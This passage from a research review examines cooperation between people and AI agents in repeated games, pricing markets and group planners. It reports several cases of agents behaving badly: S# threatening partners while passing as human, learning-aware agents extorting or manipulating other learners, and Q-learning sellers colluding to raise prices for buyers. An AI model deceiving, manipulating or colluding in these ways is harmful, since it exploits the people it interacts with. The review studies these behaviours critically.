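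No people played with any of these programs, so the simulations show what selfish agents learn from playing each other and give only indirect evidence of how people would respond to them.

### Learning which strategy to use

Q-learning is also far too slow to start from scratch with a person, who may play only fifty rounds. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested a faster method called S++. Before play begins, S++ computes several strategies, called "experts", from the game's payoffs. It then learns which of them to follow.

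The version that played with people had thirteen experts. Five each aimed for a particular way of sharing the gains, some fair and some favouring one player, and stuck to it whatever the partner did. Another five aimed for the same outcomes but punished a partner who departed from the plan until the partner no longer profited from having done so. The remaining three included one that maximised its guaranteed payoff and one that modelled the partner and learned the most profitable reply.

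S++ chooses among them by means of an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It considers only experts whose highest expected payoff reaches that level, picks one, and follows it for several rounds. Then it adjusts the level:

new aspiration = w × old aspiration + (1 − w) × average payoff just earned,

where w lies between 0 and 1.

For example, S++ might play a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5, 3, 1 and 0, with an aspiration of 4 and w at 0.8. Mutual cooperation pays only 3, so S++ ignores the experts that aim for it and tries those that would get more than an equal share. If the partner resists and both players end up earning 1 point, the aspiration falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92, which makes the 3 points from mutual cooperation good enough. Similarly, when S++ played a copy of itself in Chicken, which has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift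 game, it first tried to bully its partner and turned to fair cooperation when that failed.

Crandall and colleagues entered S++ in a tournament of 25 algorithms, covering 144 types of two-player game in which each player chooses between two moves. Games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and the algorithms were ranked on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case payoff and survival in evolving populations. S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. Win-stay-lose-shift and a generous form of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas, but their average ranks overall were only about 18 and 15 because they did not suit the other games. Plain Q-learning averaged about 14. A fixed rule that fits one game is a poor choice for an agent that may face any of 144, and learning had a clear advantage in this tournament.

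S++ did not keep that advantage when it played with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People who played each other also failed to cooperate consistently, whereas S++ cooperated readily with its own copies.

### What messages added

Crandall and colleagues then built S#, which adds messaging to S++. At the start of each round, players could send free, non-binding messages from a set list. S# uses them to announce the plan of the expert it is following, threaten punishment for departures from that plan, and signal when it has forgiven one. If its partner proposes a plan that could meet its aspiration, S# favours experts that fit the plan, but it gives less weight to proposals from partners who break their own.

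In the final experiment, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were paired with S# or with each other. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, even though S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred, and less praise, than people did.

Learning can't explain the doubling, because S# learned in the same way when nobody could send messages. Human pairs gained as much from talking as the mixed pairs did, which also suggests this. Measuring what learning added would require a fixed reciprocal program that could send the same messages, and neither the first nor the final experiment included one.

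Two of S#'s behaviors did matter, and a fixed program could have both. S# rarely broke off cooperation once it was established, and it usually did what it had announced. Many people broke off cooperation and didn't do what they had announced, and breaking it off nearly always reduced their earnings. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept cooperating and kept their word as reliably as S#, human pairs would have cooperated almost as often as two copies of S#.

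Learning probably contributed most where the right plan was not obvious. In one game, two players shared nine blocks and did best by taking turns at the most valuable set. Tit-for-tat has no ready equivalent in such a game. An early version of S#, which could send messages but not respond to them, earned substantially more when playing this game with people if it used messages. The case for a learning agent is weaker in a single known dilemma, and weaker still if people know that they are playing with an AI agent, since S++ loses its advantage over human partners once its identity is disclosed.

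### A payoff maximiser trained on people

S++ and S# contain fair strategies that their designers put there. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested what happens without that help. Their 1,847 online participants each played ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one of three kinds of partner, and knew which kind it was:

- other participants,
- an imitator, which drew a past participant at random for each game and copied what that person had done in similar situations,
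- a maximiser, which had learned by reinforcement learning to earn as much as it could against the imitator.

The imitator behaves like a person, so less cooperation with it than with a person shows the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. A further fall in cooperation with the maximiser reflects its different behaviour and perhaps also its description, because people knew it was meant to maximise profit.

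The experiment was designed around a threshold for the continuation probability. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1, a lone defector earns 1.6 and a lone cooperator earns −0.8. These two payoffs are usually written as 1 + g and −l, so g is 0.6 and l is 0.8.

Now suppose a player thinks that the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. By playing grim trigger, the player expects 1/(1 − d) from a partner of the cooperative sort and −l from a defector. By always defecting, the player expects 1 + g and 0. Grim trigger does at least as well on average if

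1/(1 − d) − l ≥ 1 + g, which is the same as d ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

Blonski and colleagues call this threshold δ*. For their payoffs it is 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. If the partner were certain to play grim trigger, the threshold would be g/(1 + g), or 0.375. Between these two values, selfish players can sustain cooperation, but cooperating is risky for anyone unsure what the partner will do.

The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round, leaving out each person's first three games.

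| Continuation probability | With a person | With the imitator | With the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

People cooperated least with the maximiser at all three probabilities, although Blonski and colleagues report a significant difference between it and the imitator only at the lower two. The maximiser opened every game with defection when the probability was 0.40 or 0.55, and with cooperation when it was 0.85. These opening moves matched the threshold δ* exactly, although the maximiser had not been given δ*. More than half of people cooperated in the opening round of their first game, but they learned from the maximiser, and by the tenth game hardly anyone cooperated with it below the threshold.

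These results are strong evidence against any general claim that learned agents sustain cooperation better than fixed ones. With the same payoffs, tit-for-tat, a one-line rule, would have made steady cooperation a person's best reply at probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55. The maximiser had learned to withhold that incentive at both probabilities. No fixed reciprocal program was tested, so it is unknown whether people would have responded to the incentive by cooperating.

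At 0.85 the maximiser was cooperative, and people took advantage of it, averaging 87 points a round to its 56. A player can earn more than the other only by defecting while the other cooperates, which opens a gap of 120 points in that round. The average gap of 31 points therefore means that people defected against a cooperating maximiser in at least a quarter of rounds. The imitator earned more than the maximiser in this setting, with 63 points. The maximiser probably did worse because it had trained against copies of people who knew they were playing with people, but then played against people who knew they were playing with a machine and cooperated less.

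### The same learner with a different objective

If the goal causes the problem, changing it should change what the same method learns. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained neural networks to play Coins, in which two players move around a small room and pick up coins in either player's colour. A player earns 1 point for every coin they take, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player therefore gains by taking every coin, but both do better if they each take only their own colour.

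All the agents used the same learning algorithm, but some learned to increase only their own score, while others also valued their partner's. The selfish agents quickly became good at collecting coins but never learned to avoid their partner's colour. Each matching coin adds a point to the combined score and each mismatching coin removes one, so taking both colours equally kept the selfish agents' combined score around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's colour, and their combined score rose markedly.

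In two experiments with 200 participants in all, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. They also liked a selfish agent better if half of its moves were random, presumably because it then took fewer of their coins. In a third experiment, 301 people could play another round with the same agent or play alone, and those who had found the agent warmer were more likely to play with it again. One participant reported feeling bad because their partner was too nice, and so trying not to take many points from it.

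Such remarks suggest that a considerate agent can restrain people, but other people may have exploited it without regret. The experiments measured how people judged the agents and whether they stayed, but not whether people cooperated more. Their clearest result is that one group of agents learned to be selfish and the other considerate, depending on what the learning rewarded.

### Teaching a learner to give way

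Another weakness of a learner that maximizes its own payoff is that its partner can train it to cooperate while the partner defects. For example, a snowdrift or Chicken game might pay 10 for defecting alone, 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for cooperating alone and 0 for mutual defection. If the partner always defects, the learner earns 4 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The partner then earns 10 every round.

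When Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with a program called Bully, which holds out for the larger share, S++ learned to accept the smaller one. That was the best reply to a partner that would not change, but it also rewarded bullying. In the longest games of the tournament, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff. S++ also bullied another learning program, which learned to accept the smaller share.

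The extortionate strategies that Hilbe and colleagues tested on students would also exploit a program that learns to maximize only its own points, because it would earn the most by cooperating with them. The students were protected by their willingness to lose money by refusing to cooperate, which such a program would not do.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, also cite work by Kastius and Schlosser in which a simple pricing rule forces a self-learning competitor to charge a high price. The rule keeps its own price low until the competitor charges the high price.

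People can't teach a fixed reciprocal agent in this way. Its rule never changes, so a partner gains nothing by holding out for it to change, and a partner who knows the rule can rely on it. Game theorists call this commitment, and it is a reason to prefer a fixed agent even where a learning agent would be easy to build.

However, a fixed agent cannot correct its mistakes. Blonski and colleagues' maximiser finished its training before it met people, and it kept losing points through misplaced trust. Committing to a greedy rule is riskier still. On worst-case payoff, Bully ranked twentieth of 25 in the longest games, while S++ ranked first. An obvious compromise is to fix how an agent answers exploitation and let it learn other things, such as which plan suits the game or whether a defection was an accident. S++ does this only in part. Its punishing experts are firm for as long as it follows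 them, but a stubborn partner can lower its aspiration until it accepts a smaller payoff.

### Cooperation that harms buyers

Keeping prices high is a form of cooperation among sellers. Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does. Buyers pay more when sellers cooperate this way, which is why competition authorities worry about programs that set prices.

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained Q-learning sellers against each other, then fixed their strategies and had the best of them compete with people. Sixty simulated buyers each bought from the cheapest seller and would pay up to 4. Competition should bring the price to 1, while sellers who cooperate perfectly can charge 4.

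| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Two programs cooperated almost perfectly, and buyers in their market spent about 238 a round, compared with about 149 in a market of two people. Replacing just one of the two people with a program made no significant difference. With experience, markets of three people rose from an average of 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, about the same as markets of three programs.

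A single program selling alongside two people lowered the price. It had learned a version of win-stay-lose-shift, charging 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. Two people trying to reach a higher price will rarely meet either condition, so the program probably kept undercutting them. Many other programs in Werner's three-seller simulations had learned complicated punishment sequences that fitted only the partners they had trained with, which would be even harder for a person to follow.

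Normann and Sternberg found the opposite effect with a hand-written rule. In their three-seller markets, each seller charged either 100 or 60. The program started at 100 and then charged 100 with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had done so in the previous round. Prices were significantly higher with one such program and two people than with three people, whether or not the people knew for certain that a program was present. When one rival undercuts the other, this program still charges the high price half of the time, while Werner's would have punished both. So in groups of three, a fixed reciprocal rule raised cooperation and a learned strategy reduced it, but the comparison is only suggestive because Werner's sellers had six prices to choose from and their market was harder to coordinate. *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of Normann and Sternberg's work, reports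 no significant effect in markets with four sellers, where a single program's retaliation probably has less effect.

If all three sellers charge 100, each earns 800 and the 24 buyers pay 2,400 in total. If all charge 60, each seller earns 480 and the buyers pay 1,440. The sellers' cooperation thus costs buyers 960 a round. It also hurt the program's owner, who earned significantly less than the other two sellers. A seller who charges 100 while a rival charges 60 sells nothing, and this will often happen to a program that keeps offering to cooperate. The owner gives up earnings to keep the price high and the rivals share the benefit, as free-riders do in a public goods game.

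Programs that only advise sellers can work against the sellers' interest. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* tested two algorithms that recommended collusive prices to groups of three sellers. Prices fell with the algorithm that recommended mild punishment for undercutting.

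## Agents trained to raise cooperation among people

Designers can reward a learning agent for how well a group of people does rather than for its own payoff. Two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind trained such agents and tested them on people playing for money. Each agent was a planner that managed the group's links or resources but did not play the game itself.

### Training on simulated people

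Reinforcement learning needs far more trial and error than people have time for, so both teams trained their planners on the results of simulated players. They built these players to behave like people they had recorded playing under simple rules. They then stopped the learning and tested the planners on new people.

McKee and colleagues simulated people with a short formula. After the first round, a simulated player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

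z = β₀ + β₁ × (number of neighbours) + β₂ × (number who cooperated) + β₃ × (share who cooperated) + θ.

The β values are the same for all players, while θ, the disposition to cooperate, differs between them. McKee and colleagues estimated these values from real people's choices. The formula doesn't include a player's earnings, so the simulated players respond to their neighbours' behaviour but not to the higher earnings from defecting.

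Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained neural networks to imitate people. Each network predicted a person's next choice from the same information the person received, and had a memory so that earlier rounds could affect the prediction.

### A planner that recommends links

McKee and colleagues used the same 16-person network game as Shirado and Christakis, in which cooperating costs 5 cents per neighbour. After each of 15 rounds, the planner recommended links to make or break, and people could refuse its recommendations. Its reward in training depended on the group's earnings and the quality of its recommendations.

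McKee and colleagues trained the planner 30 times from different random starting points, for up to 50 million simulated rounds each. The runs gave similar results, and they chose one of the best planners for the experiment. They compared it with three other conditions.

| Planner | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, links never change | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
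| Hand-written clustering rule | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Across all groups, 69.5% of people cooperated in the first round. Cooperation then declined in the first three conditions and rose with the trained planner.

The clustering rule, which followed Shirado and Christakis's approach, recommended first cutting links between cooperators and defectors, then linking cooperators to each other. It had the same powers as the trained planner, so the 16.5-percentage-point difference between them must come from how they used those powers. Random recommendations also did better than none, probably because people could accept the links they liked and refuse the others.

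The trained planner's groups probably played later than the others, because the simulated players used to train it were based on data from the other three conditions. People were therefore not randomly assigned between the trained planner and the other conditions. However, two more planners that McKee and colleagues tested afterwards did badly, so later participants were not simply more cooperative.

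### How the planner treated defectors

The trained planner recommended almost every possible link between two cooperators and tried to cut almost every link between two defectors. As the game went on, it recommended fewer new links between cooperators and defectors and more cuts to existing ones. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations a round to link with cooperators in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four.

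Cooperators ended up in a densely connected core, with about six more links each than defectors. Defectors moved to the edge of the network, where their few neighbours were nearly all cooperators. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory because the planner kept defectors in contact with cooperators instead of isolating them.

In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, the bots that introduced people to cooperators did so even for defectors, and cooperation fell to 31.7%. But those bots only added links, and each new link makes cooperating more expensive. Someone with ten neighbours saves 50 cents a round by defecting, compared with 20 cents for someone with four. The trained planner also gave defectors cooperative neighbours but kept the number small, so defectors saw mostly cooperation and could cooperate at little cost.

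Two follow-up experiments support this explanation. One planner made about as many links as the trained planner but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation declined in its 12 groups. Another made as many links as it could, and cooperation in its 13 groups fell faster than in groups whose links never changed. Neither experiment varied the number of a defector's neighbours separately from how those neighbours behaved, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

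Under the trained planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. Under the clustering rule, defectors' advantage gradually disappeared, yet fewer people cooperated. So people did not just do what paid best, at least over 15 rounds. It is uncertain whether this would last in a longer game, because the planner had trained on simulated players who could not discover that defecting paid more, and real people might.

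### A planner that divides a common pool

Koster and colleagues' planner controlled money instead of links. Four players shared a pool that started at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner divided the pool among the players, who chose how much to keep and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could not recover once it was empty.

To keep the pool from shrinking, players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%. If all four receive 50 units and return that share, each can keep about 14 units every round. A player who keeps all 50 earns more that round but leaves less for everyone in later rounds.

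The experiment's hand-written rules combined equal shares with shares that depended on what each player had returned. If R is the size of the pool, a player received

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of all units returned last round).

With w = 1, everyone receives the same offer. A unit that a player returns becomes 1.4 units but adds at most 0.35 to that player's next offer, so the player is tempted to keep it, as in a public goods game. With w = 0, offers are proportional to returns. As long as the pool is below its maximum, a player who returns a unit gets 1.4 back, which removes the temptation. However, a player who returns nothing even once never receives anything again.

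In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each of three hand-written rules and 40 under the trained planner. Games lasted 40 rounds, though players did not know this. Under the equal rule, 5% of games ended with the pool intact. The share was 30% under a mixed rule with w = 0.5 and 60% under the proportional rule, but none of the proportional-rule games that kept the pool intact ended with all four players still taking part.

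The trained planner sustained 65% of its games, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. Koster and colleagues report that its players kept about 150% more in total than players under the proportional rule. Its players also shared the gains more equally, with a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) of just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4. However, the planner did not keep significantly more players active than the mixed rule did.

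The planner usually stopped giving to a player who returned nothing, but only for about one to five rounds. It then made the player a generous offer, much as a forgiving form of tit-for-tat returns to cooperation. Unlike an ordinary group member, it could withhold money from one free-rider and keep giving to everyone else. It also divided the pool more equally when there was more in it.

### A formula that did almost as well

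Koster and colleagues turned the last of these patterns into a rule that they could explain to players. They let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)^22.

The exponent, 22, was chosen by testing a range of values on the simulated players. This value makes the rule almost entirely proportional unless the pool is nearly full.

| Units in the pool | Part divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
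|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 units |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 units |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 units |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 units |

Players can return only whole units, so someone offered less than one unit cannot contribute. Under this formula, a player who has dropped out stays out until the pool reaches about 169 units. The remaining players first rebuild the pool, and those who dropped out then receive enough to take part again. If the rule readmitted them earlier, the amounts they were offered would be too small to make much difference.

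In a second experiment, the formula and the trained planner did about equally well, and players under both kept more than under the proportional rule. The formula distributed the gains more equally than the planner. Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner on simulated players based on 990 human games. A third experiment compared this planner with the formula, and 80 groups played under each. Players earned more in total under the planner, but their earnings were again less equal.

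People nevertheless preferred the formula, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions. Players under the formula read how it worked, while those under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

The fourth experiment came closest to testing whether cooperation lasts. Groups played three games in a row, averaging 27.5 rounds each, under either the second planner or the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the amount players kept grew with the planner and fell with the proportional rule. The planner's strategy stayed fixed throughout, so the improvement came from people getting used to it.

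### The benefit of learning and the benefit of the role

Neither planner faced the dilemma, because McKee and colleagues' planner had no money to lose if a defector exploited a cooperator, and Koster and colleagues' planner decided how much everyone received. The planners' success therefore does not show that a trained player would do better than one with a fixed strategy.

Comparisons within each experiment are more informative because the powers stay the same. The equal rule controlled the whole pool, but the pool was still lost in 95% of games, so power without a suitable rule was not enough. Training led researchers to better rules in both experiments, but hand-written copies of those rules did about as well as the first trained planner in each. Learning gave a further advantage only when Koster and colleagues retrained their planner with more data.

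*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise reduces a trained planner to simple rules based on the amount of a shared resource and each member's number of links. It tests the planner only on simulated players whose strategies evolve. The two planners that managed groups of real people had finished learning before the final tests, so those experiments provide no evidence about learning during play.

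### When simulated people are wrong

A planner trained to influence simulated people may fail with real people who behave differently. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such methods by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), gives the example of the "AI Economist", which learned to set taxes for simulated workers. It taxed people on low incomes at up to 80%, a higher rate than it set for people who earned more. Few governments could introduce such a policy, even if it worked well in the simulation.

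Imitating real people reduces this problem, but people's behaviour depends on the planner they have experienced, so recordings made under a poor rule may not show how they would act under a good one. Tacchetti and colleagues note that designers need good models of people to train a planner, but need the planner to collect the data for those models.

One solution is to test a planner on people, add the new data to the simulation and train again, as Koster and colleagues did once. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another project, which started with a planner that divided money at random. After about seven cycles, people preferred the trained planner to strong rules that researchers had designed. Such a planner learns from people between deployments but stays fixed during each one.

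Koster and colleagues' simulations correctly predicted how real groups would do under the formula, although the simulated players had never trained on games that used it. This is good evidence that the simulations are accurate for games of a similar length with participants like those tested, who all came from the United Kingdom and the United States. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that games under the first planner would last 271 rounds on average, since the human games stopped after 40.

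People may also change their behaviour because they know a planner will learn from it. For example, a fishing crew that expects its current catch to determine its future quota has a reason to catch more now. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could influence a planner's training in this way, and that a trained participant might disrupt even a well-designed planner.

### Agents that anticipate a partner's learning

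An agent that plays the game itself can also be trained to influence other players. An early approach gave a learned agent the logic of tit-for-tat. In a game such as Coins, a single step is not clearly cooperation or defection, so the agent has no obvious move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) solved this in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* by training two policies beforehand, one cooperative and one that protects the agent from exploitation.

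The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. Once this estimate passes a threshold, the agent switches to the protective policy for enough turns to cancel the gain, then cooperates again. The agent learns both policies but switches between them according to a hand-written reciprocal rule.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, wanted agents to learn reciprocity. An ordinary learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed and changes its own to raise its payoff. An agent using their method, LOLA, also accounts for how that change will affect what its partner learns.

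Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and ∇₂ the same for θ₂. An ordinary learner adds δ∇₁V₁ to θ₁, where δ is the size of its learning step. LOLA adds

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the size of the partner's learning step. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain or lose from a change in the partner's strategy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own strategy affects what the partner learns to do. (The raised T only indicates how to multiply the two.) Together they push the agent towards strategies that teach the partner to act in the agent's interest.

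For example, suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. The partner cooperates in half of all rounds, and the agent is 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner has cooperated than after a defection. This difference, q, is 0.2. Raising q makes the agent cooperate more often, which loses it 0.5 points per unit of q, so an ordinary learner lowers q. But a higher q also gives the partner more reason to cooperate. LOLA accounts for this with an extra term, η × (3 − 0.2) × 3, or 8.4η, where η is the partner's learning rate. If η is above about 0.06, this term exceeds the loss and the agent learns to reciprocate more. If the partner does not learn, η is 0 and so is the extra term.

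Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 a round, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for pairs of ordinary learners. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more.

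These agents had direct access to the numbers that defined their partner's strategy, which is impossible with a person. When they had to estimate the strategy from the partner's moves in Coins, about 60% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with 80% with direct access. LOLA also assumes its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return. A person might learn more slowly than the agent assumes, or realise what it is doing and resist.

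### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why agents that try to shape each other can end up cooperating. It found that learning-aware agents extort ordinary learners, pushing them to cooperate while taking more of the gain themselves. When two learning-aware agents meet, each one's extortion rewards the other for cooperating more, and both become cooperative. But a population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because they needed ordinary learners among their training partners to discover that they could influence anyone.

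In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect without building in any assumption about how partners learn. Their agents used neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. The agents played half their training games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they faced. They learned to work out a partner's strategy and adjust to it within a 100-round game, and they eventually cooperated with each other. Agents that trained only with other learners, or knew which kind of partner they faced, ended up defecting.

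Weis and colleagues also froze the weights of one of the networks after training it only on fixed strategies, and it still adapted to its partner within a game. Evidence of this kind is needed before treating a pre-trained agent as one that learns in use. However, a new agent trained against the frozen network learned to extort it.

Researchers are extending these methods to larger groups and to language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version that works with more than two agents. Roughly, it favours actions that benefit another agent when the learner's own earlier results were better than expected, and actions that harm the other agent when those results were worse. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to agents built on language models. It also notes that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on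 a partner's learning, whereas later methods can plan for longer-term effects.

Foerster, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues tested their agents only with other programs. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the nearest equivalent with people, an experiment in which a planner trained on simulated players who were themselves learning. The planner learned to "shepherd" them towards contributing to a common fund, and its policy also worked with new groups of people playing for real money. But this agent, too, decided how to share out the fund instead of being one of the players. There appears to be no published test of a learning-aware agent that faces a social dilemma alongside people as an ordinary player.

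### Where influence becomes manipulation

An agent that anticipates how people learn could either exploit them or help them cooperate, depending on its reward, and the training method does nothing to prevent exploitation. Tacchetti and colleagues mention researchers who used similar cycles of imitation and training to build an adversary that undermined people's choices in a simple decision task.

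Making people better off is not a sufficient safeguard. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' games, players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The learning-aware agent got ordinary learners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. A person in the same position might welcome the extra apples and still object to how the agent got their help.

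A planner that works for the whole group may still recommend choices that leave some people worse off for the benefit of others. In McKee and colleagues' game, a cooperator who accepted a recommended link to a defector lost money on it unless the defector began cooperating, even though the link could help the group. People could refuse, which limits the planner's power, but they could judge a recommendation properly only if they knew whose interests it served.

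Players in Koster and colleagues' study could not refuse the planner's decisions about the pool, so they had even more need to know how it made them. A formula is easier to disclose than a neural network. In the second experiment, players who had read an explanation of the formula did about as well as those under the trained planner, so in that game a designer could influence people without hiding the method.

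## Partners known to be machines, from simple bots to language models

People may cooperate less with a partner simply because they believe it is a machine rather than a human. Researchers call this the machine penalty. It would make the choice between a fixed and a learned strategy matter less, because both kinds of agent would face it.

Harrell and Traeger found such a penalty in pairs, as did Blonski and colleagues. Mutzner and colleagues found no clear sign of one when people saw only a group's total contribution. Whether a better strategy can overcome the penalty depends on what causes it.

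### A learning bot that did better in disguise

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 online participants play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, the learning program that did so well in Crandall and colleagues' tournament. They told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people think the partner is.

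People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with a human partner. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. S++ therefore drew more cooperation than a real person did when people thought it was human, but not when they knew it was a bot. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with S++ held steady. Mainly because of this decline, people were cooperating as much with an S++ they knew to be a bot as with a human partner by the end.

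The label made no clear difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even if it had made the same moves as a supposed human. Good behaviour by the bot did not close this gap later in the game. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people, in effect, that they would do better to treat the bot like a human, but these people behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

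The penalty also affected what S++ learned. Its aspiration level, the payoff it treats as achievable, fell further when people knew it was a bot, because they defected more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so an agent that learns from people can become less cooperative when they defect. Tit-for-tat would also answer each defection, but it would cooperate again once its partner did, even after a long run of defections.

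S++ was the only program in the experiment, so the results can't show whether the penalty depends on a bot's strategy, as Harrell and Traeger's second experiment suggests it does.

### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

People could cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they feel freer to exploit it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by asking people what they expected their partner to do. Across nine experiments, nearly 2,000 participants played once with an anonymous person or with an AI designed to choose as people do.

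In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. In the reciprocity game, which Karpus and colleagues designed, the players take turns. If both cooperate, the first player makes the last move, either splitting four stars equally or taking all of them. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

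| Decision | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity game, final decision | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. Among second players in the trust game, for example, 83% had expected the AI to cooperate and 79% had expected a human to. But people cooperated less with the AI when they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt and for the first player in the trust game, anyone who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating, and there people cooperated about as much with the AI as with a person.

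The stag hunt also tests whether people simply want to beat a machine, because a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Few people did this to the AI. In the reciprocity game, people who took everything from an AI reported less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

The evidence is much stronger in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for those two games, and with two-sided tests both results would just miss significance at the usual 5% level.

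These games were played once, so the AI could not retaliate. Defecting against a cooperative partner in a one-shot game earns more and brings no later penalty, as it does against an agent that always cooperates. Guilt and a sense of obligation are the main reasons not to exploit the partner. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. An agent that answers defection with defection depends less on that obligation, because it also gives people a selfish reason to cooperate.

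### Who receives the machine's earnings

When a company or a person deploys an AI agent, somebody bears its losses. Exploiting it is therefore different from exploiting an AI that has no use for money, which may seem harmless. Karpus and colleagues tested one version of this difference in four further experiments. Half of the participants learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, while the others got only a short description of it.

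People still exploited both kinds of AI in the trust game. They cooperated more in Chicken than earlier participants had, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. An institution may also seem too remote to arouse sympathy. Karpus and colleagues distinguish benefiting an institution from benefiting a particular person, and leave the second case open.

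However, having a person behind the machine may not restore trust. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research on language models that act on another person's behalf, in which people became less trusting. This is only indirect evidence about whether people would take money from such an agent, because trusting a partner is a different decision from declining to exploit one.

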